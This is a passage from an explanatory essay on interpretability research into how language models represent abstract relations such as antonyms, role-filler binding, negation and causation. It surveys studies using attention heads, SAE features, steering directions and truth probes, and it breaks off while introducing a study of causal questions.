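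A head also applies a second fixed matrix to whatever it copies. The forum post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads in models of various sizes and architectures where this matrix turns "hot" into "cold", "true" into "false" and "north" into "south". The proof against a fixed vector doesn't apply to a matrix, which can turn "big" into "small" and "small" back into "big".

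Activations determine whether the model computes an opposite, and weights determine what the opposite is. Even a perfect dictionary of features would include only the trigger for this operation, because it describes activations, and the weights are the same whether or not the prompt calls for an opposite. The circuit view therefore predicts that disabling the right heads would stop the model from producing antonyms even if the "opposite" features remained fully active.

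Kamath and colleagues found something similar for a relation when they asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not match. The heads then activated features for plausible properties or for discordant statements. When the researchers replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to recall the right colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

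The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A relation that applies to both bananas and sums is fairly abstract, and the comparison happens in the heads' weights, while the features only record the result. This evidence comes from only a few prompts, though, and Anthropic researchers have warned that a head can behave quite differently on broad text than on a particular dataset.

### Roles and fillers

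Unlike agreement, causation is not symmetric, so a network has to record which event is the cause and which is the effect. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed doing this with a tensor product representation, which assigns a vector to each word (the filler) and each role. It binds a word to its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which produces a grid of numbers. The grids for all the pairs in a sentence are then added together.

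Let "drought" be (1, 2), "famine" (3, 1), the role of cause (1, 0) and the role of effect (1, 1). Binding "drought" to the role of cause gives a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). Binding "famine" to the role of effect gives a grid with the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The sum of the two grids has the rows (4, 3) and (3, 1).

Taking the dot product of each row with (1, −1) recovers the cause. This vector's dot product is 1 with the cause role and 0 with the effect role, so whatever is bound to the effect role drops out. The vector (0, 1) recovers the effect in the same way.

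| Claim | Rows of the grid | Cause, read with (1, −1) | Effect, read with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drought caused the famine | (4, 3) and (3, 1) | (1, 2), drought | (3, 1), famine |
| The famine caused the drought | (4, 1) and (3, 2) | (3, 1), famine | (1, 2), drought |

The two grids differ, and a linear readout recovers each event, but no number in a grid belongs to only one event or role. For example, the 4 in the first grid is the sum of 1 from the drought and 3 from the famine.

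Zhang and McCoy tested whether language models store sentences in this way. They used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs, and recorded the activation on the full stop. They trained a formula to predict this activation from three pairs: the subject role with its noun, the verb role with its verb, and the object role with its noun. The formula explained over 60% of the variance in three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and over 90% in models designed to represent whole sentences as vectors.

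A good fit wouldn't show that the models use this structure, so the researchers also changed activations directly. The model had to complete "the student will be seen by the" after a sentence about an actor seeing the student. In ordinary activation patching, they replaced an activation with the one from a version with a linguist instead of the actor. They also calculated replacements by using the formula to predict how the activation should change with the subject. The calculated patches had nearly the same effects as the ordinary ones at every layer and token position.

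Role-filler binding predicts that "linguist" contributes the same vector as a subject and as an object, combined with a different role each time. If a network instead had unrelated units for "linguist as subject" and "linguist as object", knowing one would not help predict the other. In an exploratory test, Zhang and McCoy left some word-role pairs out of the formula's training data, and the formula could still approximate activations that contained those pairs.

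The same activations can look like a collection of separate features. Zhang and McCoy used their formula to construct an SAE with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". In the three language models, these features distinguished sentences with the pair from sentences without it 95% to almost 100% of the time. A researcher who found these features might conclude that the network stores each pair as a separate unit, and miss the structure that connects the pairs.

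The experiment, however, is far from showing that a network represents causation. The researchers chose the roles themselves, and the subject always comes first in their sentences, so "subject" could just mean "first noun". Finding a role for causes would require sentences such as "the famine resulted from the drought", where the cause comes second.

### Modules of features

Another possibility is that features are the right units but a concept needs several of them. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. They recorded the most active SAE features in every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations rose and fell together across a prompt. The linked features formed modules, some of which represented a concept, such as China, and others a relation,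 such as "capital city".

When asked for the capital of China, the model normally answers "Beijing". With the China module removed, its top answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid. With the module for capitals removed, the model gave more probability to words such as "China" and "Shanghai".

The researchers then removed one module and strengthened another, to see whether the model would answer a question that nobody had asked. For instance, they replaced China with Nigeria, or "capital" with "language". These are the average success rates:

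| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to a verb, such as its past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The researchers repeated the experiment on the questions about countries, using only the most influential feature from each module. The success rates fell to 83%, 83% and 75%. A drop like this is expected if concepts are spread over groups of features, but not if one feature carries the whole concept. Still, 83% is high for a single feature, so the two views differ partly in degree.

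The average for verbs combines very different results. Changing the relation to "first letter" worked 81% of the time, but changing it to "antonym", "synonym" or "past tense" never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that the successful modules promote a type of answer, such as cities or Spanish words. Antonyms have no such type, because almost any word is the antonym of something. The researchers therefore expect attention heads to handle antonyms, which fits what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude.

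"Capital city" is thus a relation only in a weak sense. A module that makes city names more likely, combined with one for China, is enough to produce "Beijing", and nothing needs to represent how a capital relates to its country. Negation and causation are more like antonyms, because neither has a fixed set of answers.

The method could also have missed a module for negation, because Deng and colleagues excluded features active on more than 1% of tokens, and a general feature for negation might exceed that limit. When they ablated such common features in preliminary experiments, the model's output became incoherent.

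### Features with more than one dimension

A single direction sometimes isn't enough to represent even one concept. Geiger and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who show that pretrained language models have some features that are multidimensional and can't be reduced to one-dimensional features.

The loop of weekdays that Olah describes shows how an operation could use more than one dimension. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). They share a first coordinate, so someone who reads or steers along that axis alone can't tell them apart. Moving one day ahead is a turn of about 51 degrees, and adding the same vector to every day can't produce it. A half turn multiplies both coordinates by −1, which suits negation better than adding a vector does.

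This version of the view is closest to the case for learned features. Researchers can still find and change the feature as a unit, but they need a plane or a larger space to do it, and a dictionary of single directions would split it into pieces.

### Meaning from a unit's place in the network

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that learned to compare relations. It takes two pairs of objects and should output "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One solution is to work out whether each pair matches and then compare the two results. Researchers found that the network did this, but they couldn't find the intermediate results in any set of neurons. They found them only after rotating the activation space of a hidden layer.

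A state inside this network represents "these two are the same" because it carries information about whether the pair matches and the network uses that information. The state can also be wrong, as when an experimenter sets it to "same" for two different objects and the network gives the wrong answer. On this account, what a state represents depends on its role in the network, so one can't tell what it represents by examining it in isolation.

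Holism makes a similar claim about language, that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to other words. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod considers whether language models support this claim. A model represents words as points in a space, with similar words near each other. The individual coordinates have no obvious meaning, and the important feature seems to be which words are neighbours. Words can have the same neighbours in two models whose spaces differ in size.

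Grindrod argues that rebuilding a word's vector from SAE features doesn't show that those features are parts of the word's meaning. This answers the objection that if the vector for "king" is the sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", perhaps words get their meanings from these parts and their neighbours don't matter. Someone could print every English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips, and reuse identical strips to rebuild different words. The strips would be real parts of the printed words, but they would reveal nothing about what the words mean.

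Grindrod also argues that learned features don't look like basic meanings. Randomly chosen ones respond to roofing materials, sports injuries or regulations for pilots. When a small model reads "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the strongest feature represents the word "grow", which leaves little for the other features to add. Large dictionaries contain far more features than there are words, so training doesn't have to find a small set of basic meanings.

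Grindrod holds that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, which requires the features to be countable. A space of directions is continuous, so there is another direction between any two features, and a network can't have a separate point for each of infinitely many meanings. Grindrod answers that most of these directions mean nothing. There is no reason to expect a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

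Holism is a good reply to the claim that features must be the atoms of meaning, but it doesn't show that single features can't represent abstract concepts. It is about where a unit's meaning comes from, not how many units carry it. A knight in chess is a knight only because of the rules and the other pieces, yet it is still a single piece. Similarly, a single feature for "not" could depend on the rest of the network for its meaning.

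Similarity also seems to be the wrong relation for concepts such as causality and negation. It is symmetric, like correlation, so it can't distinguish cause from effect. People use "hot" and "cold" in many of the same contexts, so similarity doesn't explain why they are opposites. A holist could add other relations, such as implication and exclusion between statements, but Grindrod's version of holism uses only similarity.

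Holism holds that a unit's meaning depends on its relations to the rest of the model, so it predicts that the same direction should mean something different when those relations change. Atomism, the opposing view, denies this. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when they moved them to other layers, which counts somewhat against a strong version of holism's prediction. But the layers of one model share a residual stream and were trained together, so a move between them leaves many of the relations intact.

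## Negation: what has been found inside language models

A model that can turn "small" into "large" may still complete sentences as if the word "not" were absent. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". BERT gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. BERT may represent negation despite these results, because "not" can change a great deal inside a model without changing which completion gets the higher probability.

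### Wrong answers from models that register the "not"

Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has one answer that suits the affirmative prompt ("frog") and one that suits the negated prompt ("dog"). They tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as assistants. The models gave the suitable answer the higher score on 92–97% of the affirmative prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones.

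They also measured sensitivity, which is how often "not" shifts the scores in the right direction. If a model scores "frog" 5 points above "dog" on the affirmative prompt and 1 point above it on the negated one, it still gives the wrong answer, but "not" has moved its preference 4 points towards the right one. The scores shifted in the right direction in 95–98% of the pairs. The measure is lenient, because a tiny shift counts as much as a large one, but models that ignored "not" would score far below 95%.

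The researchers attribute the errors to attention heads in the later layers, which promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", even when "not" comes between them. To disable these heads, they allowed the last token of the prompt to attend only to itself and to the first token. These two tokens already receive 64–80% of its attention, so the change is fairly mild. Applying it from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. The researchers picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts, which slightly overstates the improvement, and about a third of the answers were still wrong.

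The shortcut seems to form early in training. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then partly recovered and levelled off. Accuracy near 50% can therefore come from two opposing mechanisms rather than from guessing.

### Suppressing "gas" or constructing "not gas"

A model could get from "not gas" to "solid" in two obvious ways. It could promote every state of matter and then push down the gases, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could build a vector for the whole phrase "not gas" that promotes solids and liquids directly, which they call construction. Only construction requires the model to represent the negated phrase.

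Information about "not" reaches the negated phrase by the fourth layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads around layer 14 of 32 then carry information from that phrase to the end of the prompt. Blocking attention around layer 14 made the model much worse at negated prompts, while blocking it around layer 17, where the shortcut heads are, made the model better at them.

The researchers compared each attention layer's output with the stored vector for every token, as the model does after its last layer, to see what the middle layers pass on. For "not gas", the output promoted "solid". For "not in Asia" it promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" it promoted "inland". They then had another language model check the ten most promoted tokens at each of layers 10 to 18. It found at least one token related to the negated phrase for over 80% of the prompts. For over 30% of the prompts,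 it found words for the excluded concept among the most suppressed tokens, such as "Europeans" when the answer must not be in Europe.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both methods and rely more on construction, but the evidence for the second claim is weaker. One related token out of 90 is enough to count as construction. The researchers also describe this check only for negated prompts, and "solid" might appear after "gas" even without a "not". Comparing the results with those for affirmative prompts would show whether it does. However, the evidence for construction peaks at layer 14, where blocking attention does the most damage, and there is no reason to expect a chance association to peak there.

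They also looked for SAE features in later layers that raised the score of the right answer, checking about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. They found interpretable ones for 8 prompts, 13 features in all:

| Negated phrase | Tokens promoted by a feature |
|---|---|
| not gases at room temperature | metal, silver, metallic |
| not in Asia | England, London, USA, Paris, UK |
| not biodegradable | plastic, trash, litter |
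| not open source (operating systems) | Win, Windows, .exe |

For the remaining prompts, either the features made no sense or the credit went to the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

These features represent the results of negating something, not negation itself. The "metal" feature, for example, is presumably also active in a sentence that only mentions metal. The features help the model answer negated questions, but they don't belong on any step of the ladder. Searching for negation by ranking features by their effect on the answer would find features for metals and plastics, because the negation happens earlier.

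### A direction that inserts and removes "not"

The most successful attempts to control negation come from translation, where the output should contain a negation exactly when the source does. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* uses 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The two sentences in a pair differ only in negation, as in "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". The researchers used 150 pairs to find a direction, 100 to adjust the method and 100 to test it, and no predicate appeared in more than one set. They studied six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

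To compute the direction, they averaged the difference between the activation on the first token of the negated verb or adjective and the activation on the same word in the affirmative sentence. While the model translated a new sentence, they tried to insert a negation by adding 2, 4 or 6 times this vector at one layer, on every token of the source, or to remove one by subtracting it. They counted a flip only if the translation had the opposite polarity, was in the right language, wasn't garbled and otherwise kept its content.

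In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, 83–100% of attempts to insert or remove a negation succeeded, depending on the language and the task. Results varied more in the other three models. Qwen3 4B inserted a negation in only 60% of the French sentences, and Llama 3.1 8B removed one from 74.5% of the Vietnamese sentences. Random directions of the same length had a median success rate of 0% for insertion in every model and language, and at most 8% for removal. They probably did better at removal because any disturbance might make a model drop a word, while putting "not" in the right place takes a specific signal.

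A direction computed from English also worked on the other three languages, inserting negations in 48–100% of cases and removing them in 77–99%. The directions from different languages were similar but far from identical, with cosines between 0.48 and 0.82. (The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

In Gemma 3 4B, one coordinate inflated the similarity between the directions. It accounted for about 90% of each direction's squared length. Removing it lowered the average cosine from 0.96 to 0.64 but changed the flip rates by less than half a percentage point on average, so the coordinate had little to do with negation.

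### Single features for negation

The same study then tested whether one SAE feature could do the job. In three of the models, the researchers ranked features by how much more active they were in negated English sentences, steered with the top candidates one at a time, and kept the one that worked best. Only a small fraction had a strong effect. These are the results for the chosen features on the test sentences, with the success rate for inserting a negation first and for removing one second:

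| Feature | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 4 | 96% / 91% | 91% / 96% | 97% / 95% | 95% / 95% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, layer 10 | 97% / 95% | 93% / 94% | 99% / 97% | 96% / 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 84% / 91% | 72% / 57% | 87% / 92% | 90% / 82% |

The features also worked in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian without any further selection, with success rates of at least 87% for the Gemma and Qwen features and at least 77% for the Llama one. On 216 longer, more natural sentences in the original four languages, the Gemma and Qwen features succeeded at least 91% of the time. The Llama feature removed negations about as reliably, but inserted them in only 68% of the French sentences and 63% of the Chinese ones.

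This is very strong evidence that one unit can control something abstract, but the three features respond to different tokens. Gemma's feature fires mainly on negation markers ("not", the Vietnamese "không", the French "ne" and "pas", and the Chinese "bù"). Llama's fires mostly on other tokens in a negated sentence, and Qwen's fires on both.

The counts for full stops are more informative than the counts for negation markers. In 150 negated English sentences, Gemma's feature fired on "not" 132 times and on "cannot" 18 times. Affirmative sentences don't contain these words, so the feature could not fire on them there. But both kinds of sentence can end in a full stop, and Qwen's feature fired on 107 full stops after negated sentences and none after affirmative ones. Llama's feature fired on 83 and none. These two features must carry information about the earlier "not".

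Gemma's feature also fires incorrectly in ways that suggest it is a fairly shallow detector. It fired 41 times on the Chinese word "hěn" ("very") in affirmative sentences, where "hěn" takes the position that "bù" ("not") would otherwise fill. It also fired on the Vietnamese word for "I" as often in affirmative sentences as in negated ones.

Gemma's feature therefore belongs on the first step of the ladder because it detects words, although those words come from several languages and share only their function. The other two features come closer to the second step because they mark a context. To reach it, they would also have to respond to wordings such as "failed to", which the sentences don't include.

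### Why a successful flip doesn't settle the step

Gemma's word detector steers about as well as Qwen's context marker, so steering success can't distinguish the steps. This is because a model translating "The door is not locked" has to carry the "not" over into the other language, but doesn't have to work out what follows about the door. Adding a feature for "red" while a model translates "the car" might well produce "the red car", but that wouldn't make the feature an operator. Similarly, a signal that a negation marker is present would be enough to explain every flip in the table.

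The interventions are also strong. The feature's vector was four times as long as the average difference between a negated and an affirmative sentence, and the researchers added it to every token of the source or, in the longer sentences, to every token of the main clause only. The researchers therefore chose what to negate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the feature would track a "not" that moved from one clause to another, as the third step requires.

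Subtracting the negation direction also changed some English translations that had no separate negation marker. When the models translated from Chinese, they sometimes expressed a negation with a single word, such as "unwilling" or "rarely". The subtraction turned "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate" and "rarely" into "often". It worked in 30 of the 44 cases that the researchers found by hand. However, the Chinese sources do have a marker, "bù", and literally contain "not willing" and "not often". Weakening the signal from "bù" would leave the model to translate "willing" and "often". Testing the direction on a negation without a marker would require a source word such as "refuse".

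A much harder test would combine the two studies by adding the feature to "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and checking whether the model names a non-amphibian, such as a dog. The same test could then be repeated for countries, materials and operating systems. If the answer changed correctly each time, this would show that the feature can at least trigger the negation operator. The translation study leaves tasks other than translation to future work.

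It does show that negation is easier to read from a model than to control. Linear probes identified a sentence's polarity perfectly in a wide range of middle layers, but steering worked best in a narrower range.

### Sharing across languages

The translation study contrasts its findings with those of Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), who found features associated with negation in two models but only weak sharing between languages. They recorded when the features were active but did not intervene on them. Both findings could be right, because a feature can fire unevenly across languages even though the model responds to its direction in all of them. Llama's feature, for example, hardly fired on the Vietnamese sentences, but steering with it still inserted a negation in 72% of them.

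Conversely, a feature that fires in every language may not have the same effect in every language. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied features that become active when a model is about to start translating. These have nothing to do with negation, but the method is the same. In both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features recurred in all four language combinations used in the search. Only one feature in each model made translations better when the researchers doubled its activation and worse when they set it to zero. These two features also worked in most of 23 language settings.

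The other 21 features in each model mostly had small or inconsistent effects. Removing one feature in Gemma 3 seriously damaged translations, lowering scores on an automatic quality measure by 10 to 20 points, but strengthening it also made them worse. The model clearly relies on that feature, and ablation alone could have made it look like the mechanism for starting a translation. The same doubts would apply to a negation feature chosen only because it fires in many languages, or only because removing it hurts performance.

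### Truth directions and the word "not"

Judging truth is a better test of negation than translation, because a model has to apply the "not" to the claim to judge whether "Paris is not in France" is true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, with negated versions of some of them. They recorded LLaMA-2 models' activations on each statement's final punctuation. An earlier patching experiment had shown that activations around the end of a statement affect whether the model labels it true.

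In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separates true from false statements changes from layer to layer. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements is opposite to the one for affirmative statements, so a probe trained on affirmative statements would get negated ones backwards. The two directions are at right angles in later layers, and later still they line up.

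Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers may represent "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. Association correlates with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones, because "Beijing is not in China" contains a closely associated pair and is false. The probability of a text shows a similar reversal. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones.

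The two directions that Bürger and colleagues describe, t_G for the truth of the whole sentence and t_P for the truth of the core claim, make this pattern easy to calculate. Going from false to true changes the activation along t_G + t_P for affirmative sentences and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and p, the cosine between these two changes is

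(g² − p²) / (g² + p²)

It is negative when the core claim dominates, zero when both are equally strong, and positive when the truth of the whole sentence dominates.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction explains in Llama 3.1 8B. Treating these shares as proportional to g² and p² gives a rough value for the cosine:

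| Layer | Share for t_G | Share for t_P | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Middle layers | larger | smaller | positive |

This matches the sequence in LLaMA-2. It also fits the researchers' finding that a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, then starts to work in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues, working with earlier models such as LLaMA3-8B, had analysed layer 12, where the two directions happen to be equally strong in Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the computation rather than a universal property. They describe the early layers as capturing polarity, but it would be more precise to say that those layers capture the truth of the core claim, because t_P alone doesn't indicate whether the sentence contains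 a "not".

So the model seems to retrieve the fact first and apply the negation over the next several layers. However, a truth direction represents the output of negation, as the "metal" feature does, rather than negation itself. The layer where it suddenly starts to match the truth of negated sentences shows roughly where the network has applied the negation.

Training can change whether a probe trained on simple statements also works on negated ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied such probes to negated statements about geography, about two thirds of the way through each network. In the original versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 8B, the probes separated true from false with the wrong sign, at −1.28 and −1.43 in units of the spread of the probe's readings. After the models were trained on example answers, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. Both original models had answered "False"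 to almost everything, and the training corrected that too. The study did not check whether the models' answers matched the probe's readings on individual statements. This kind of training is not always necessary, since the original versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly.

### What happens when a truth direction is changed

Marks and Tegmark also intervened. They asked LLaMA-2 to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" as true or false, and added a truth direction to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect. A score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels real truths, or the reverse. The direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in a separate set:

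| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same plus their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Including negated statements cancels t_P, because the core claim is true in half of the true sentences and half of the false ones. That leaves mostly t_G, and the effect was stronger in every column. This suggests the model's answer depends on the truth of the whole sentence. But the test statements were all affirmative, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would handle negated ones.

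The direction in the last row came from text that makes no factual claims, sorted by whether the final word was likely or unlikely. Probes trained on the same text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, yet adding the direction often made the model call a false statement true. This is another reason for caution about steering, since a direction can evidently change an answer about truth while representing something closer to predictability.

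### An exclusive-or that the network may not have computed

The truth of a whole sentence is the exclusive-or of whether its core claim is true and whether that claim is negated, so a probe that can read the sentence's truth seems to show that the model has applied the negation. The 2024 forum debate casts doubt on this inference, because probes could also read the exclusive-or of pairs of features that a model would have no reason to combine. A small example shows how this could be a by-product of the way a network encodes the two features.

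Suppose a network stores the truth of the core claim in its first coordinate, and "not" tilts the direction slightly. A true claim is then (1, 0.1) in an affirmative sentence and (1, −0.1) in a negated one. The vectors for a false claim are the negatives of these, (−1, −0.1) and (−1, 0.1).

| Sentence | Activation | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 0.1) | yes |
| Paris is not in France | (1, −0.1) | no |
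| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −0.1) | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | (−1, 0.1) | yes |

The second coordinate is positive exactly when the sentence is true. If there is little noise, a linear probe can reach 100% accuracy on all four types, even though no part of the network has computed the truth of a negated sentence or uses the second coordinate.

A by-product of this kind should be small. In the example, the exclusive-or accounts for about 1% of the variation. The corresponding direction in Llama 3.1 8B is t_G, and at layer 7 it already accounts for about a fifth of what t_G and t_P explain together. By the middle layers it accounts for more than t_P. A slight tilt wouldn't produce an effect that large, so the model probably computes the exclusive-or in this case.

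Researchers can check the size in any model with a design like Vicidomini's, in which each fact appears in four forms: true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated. Subtracting the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones, separately for affirmative and negated sentences, gives two directions. Their sum points along t_G and their difference along t_P. All four forms are needed to separate t_G from t_P.

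### Comparing the polarity of two statements

Judging whether "Paris is not in France" is true requires knowledge of geography as well as an understanding of negation. Doan and colleagues removed the need for outside knowledge by putting all the facts in the prompt. The model reads one or three statements such as "John did not visit PlaceA", followed by a claim such as "John visited PlaceA", and has to answer that the claim must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. If a statement describes the same event as the claim, the claim is true if both are negated or neither is, and false if only one is. If no statement describes that event, the claim cannot be determined, whether or not any of the sentences are negated.

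This task is hard for small models. The researchers tried seven, of which only three scored above 85% on every part, and studied two of those three, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Adding or removing a "not" in the matching statement shifted Qwen3-8B's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant statement. The model therefore tracks which statement a "not" belongs to.

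The researchers then looked for groups of 64 directions that carry particular pieces of this information. They trained each group so that copying that part of an activation from one prompt into another would change the answer as the hypothesis predicts. Such training could easily find something that merely controls the answer, so they added controls. To identify the claim's polarity, for instance, they copied from a prompt in which the polarities of both the statement and the claim were reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so both prompts have the same answer. Copying the answer would change nothing, while copying the claim's polarity alone should turn "true" into "false". The table gives the success rate on the hardest control for each piece of information, measured at the end of the claim:

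| Information | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 77% | 88% |
| Polarity of the matching statement | 68% | 70% |
| Whether the two polarities agree | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Whether the events match | 88% | 91% |

The result for individual polarities is the best evidence for the third step of the ladder. The information belongs to one statement among several, and the controls rule out the simplest alternative, that the directions just encode the answer. The polarity also carried over between events: copying the same polarity from a prompt about another event left the answer correct in 88–98% of cases, while copying the opposite polarity produced the predicted change in 77–95%. However, these are groups of directions rather than single features. The smallest groups the researchers tried had 16 directions, and nobody knows whether one would be enough. The events were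 also new only as combinations of the same 50 names and a short list of verbs and places.

The near-perfect result for agreement is less impressive than it looks. When the events match, agreement always means "true", so these directions might simply carry the verdict. To separate the two, the researchers copied from prompts in which the events did not match and the answer was "cannot be determined". If the directions carried agreement, the source's polarities should still decide whether the answer changes. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

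| Source of the copied part | Same relation: answer stays | Opposite relation: answer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Events match | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Events do not match | 11.0% | 99.9% |

Copying from a non-matching prompt nearly always reversed the answer, whatever the relation between its polarities, so the 99.9% in the bottom row does not count as a success. This may be partly due to the search, because its training examples never included a non-matching source with the same relation. A different group of directions might work better.

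The evidence that the model combines the two pieces of information is firmer. The researchers took a prompt whose answer was "cannot be determined" and copied in the matching directions from one prompt and the agreement directions from another. Copying both produced the intended "true" or "false" in 63–99% of cases, while copying only one did so in at most 12.5%. A negation that takes effect only when the contents match is close to the fourth step, although it requires two groups of directions and the layers after them.

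### Negation without a negation word

"Failed to" denies that something happened without using "not", so it is a good test of whether a unit tracks meaning. Doan and colleagues found directions using only "did not", then tested them on five other wordings. The agreement directions transferred to "failed to" in at least 98% of cases. This would be striking if the directions represented agreement, but they may instead carry the model's verdict, which would transfer because it is the same however the model arrives at it.

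The directions for the claim's polarity are more informative because they have to respond to the negation itself. On the hardest control, "failed to" had the lowest success rate of the six wordings in both models, at 60% in Phi-4 Mini and 67% in Qwen3-8B. The best wordings reached 88% and 92%, respectively. The models seem to represent "failed to" in partly the same way as "did not".

There is less evidence on other hidden negations. Zhou and colleagues leave out words such as "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody", and the translation study leaves out prefixes and verbs such as "lack". "No one visited PlaceA" doesn't fit the scheme of Doan and colleagues. It contradicts "John visited PlaceA", but because the subjects differ, the scheme treats the two sentences as describing separate events and returns "cannot be determined".

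## Causality: what has been found inside language models

There is much less evidence about causation than about negation. Researchers have used single features to insert and remove a "not" in several languages, and have found directions that track which statement is negated. For causation, the evidence consists of features whose labels suggest the concept, one detailed study of a probe, a study of connectives such as "because", and some experiments on small models trained on simulated data. None of this work shows that changing a single feature in a language model changes what the model treats as the cause of an event.

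### Features labelled "cause and effect"

Neuronpedia is a website for browsing learned features. It lists the tokens that each feature's direction promotes most strongly, along with a short label that a language model has written. The label is a hypothesis about the feature, and often a generous one. These five features have causal labels:

| Location | Label | Some of the most promoted tokens |
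|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, before the first layer | explanations or justifications for statements | "Because", "because", "Therefore", "Whereas", "Although" |
| GPT-2 small, before the first layer | phrases indicating causality or consequences | "Due", "due", "Upon", "Depending", "Because" |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 | phrases that indicate reasoning or causation | "because", "if", "when", "since" |
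| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 | concepts related to cause-and-effect relationships | "causal", "cause", "causes" |
| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 | cause and effect | "resulting", "effectively", "thus", "leading" |

The labels of the two GPT-2 features can't be right, because both features are word detectors, on the first step of the ladder. Before the first layer, the residual stream at a token contains only the token's own vector and information about its position, so a feature there can't respond to a phrase, let alone to an explanation. The "Due" feature that Neuronpedia associates with causality can't distinguish "due to the rain" from "the rent is due". Neuronpedia's feature for explanations also promotes both "because", which introduces a cause, and "therefore", which introduces an effect.

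Neuronpedia's layer 31 feature probably represents a word too. All ten of its top tokens are forms or fragments of "cause" and "causal", and it is in the model's last layer, where features often help choose the next word. Neuronpedia's layer 17 feature weakly promotes a wider range of words, including "if" and "when", which needn't involve causes. It might mark the point where a subordinate clause is about to begin.

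The feature in the 70-billion-parameter model is the best candidate for the second step, a marker of causal contexts. Nearly all of its top tokens, including a Chinese word for "lead to", introduce an effect, and they have little else in common. But the feature also slightly suppresses "inducing" and "sparking", which introduce effects too, so it may have more to do with certain phrasings than with causality. One could test whether it tracks causal roles by comparing its activity in "the drought caused the famine" and "the famine resulted from the drought", then swapping the two events in each sentence.

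### A probe that disagrees with the answer

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed study of causal questions in ordinary language models. It uses CLadder, a benchmark of short stories followed by yes-or-no questions about causes. In 80 of the benchmark's questions, the evidence in the story contradicts common sense. A story might describe a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The model should answer according to the story.

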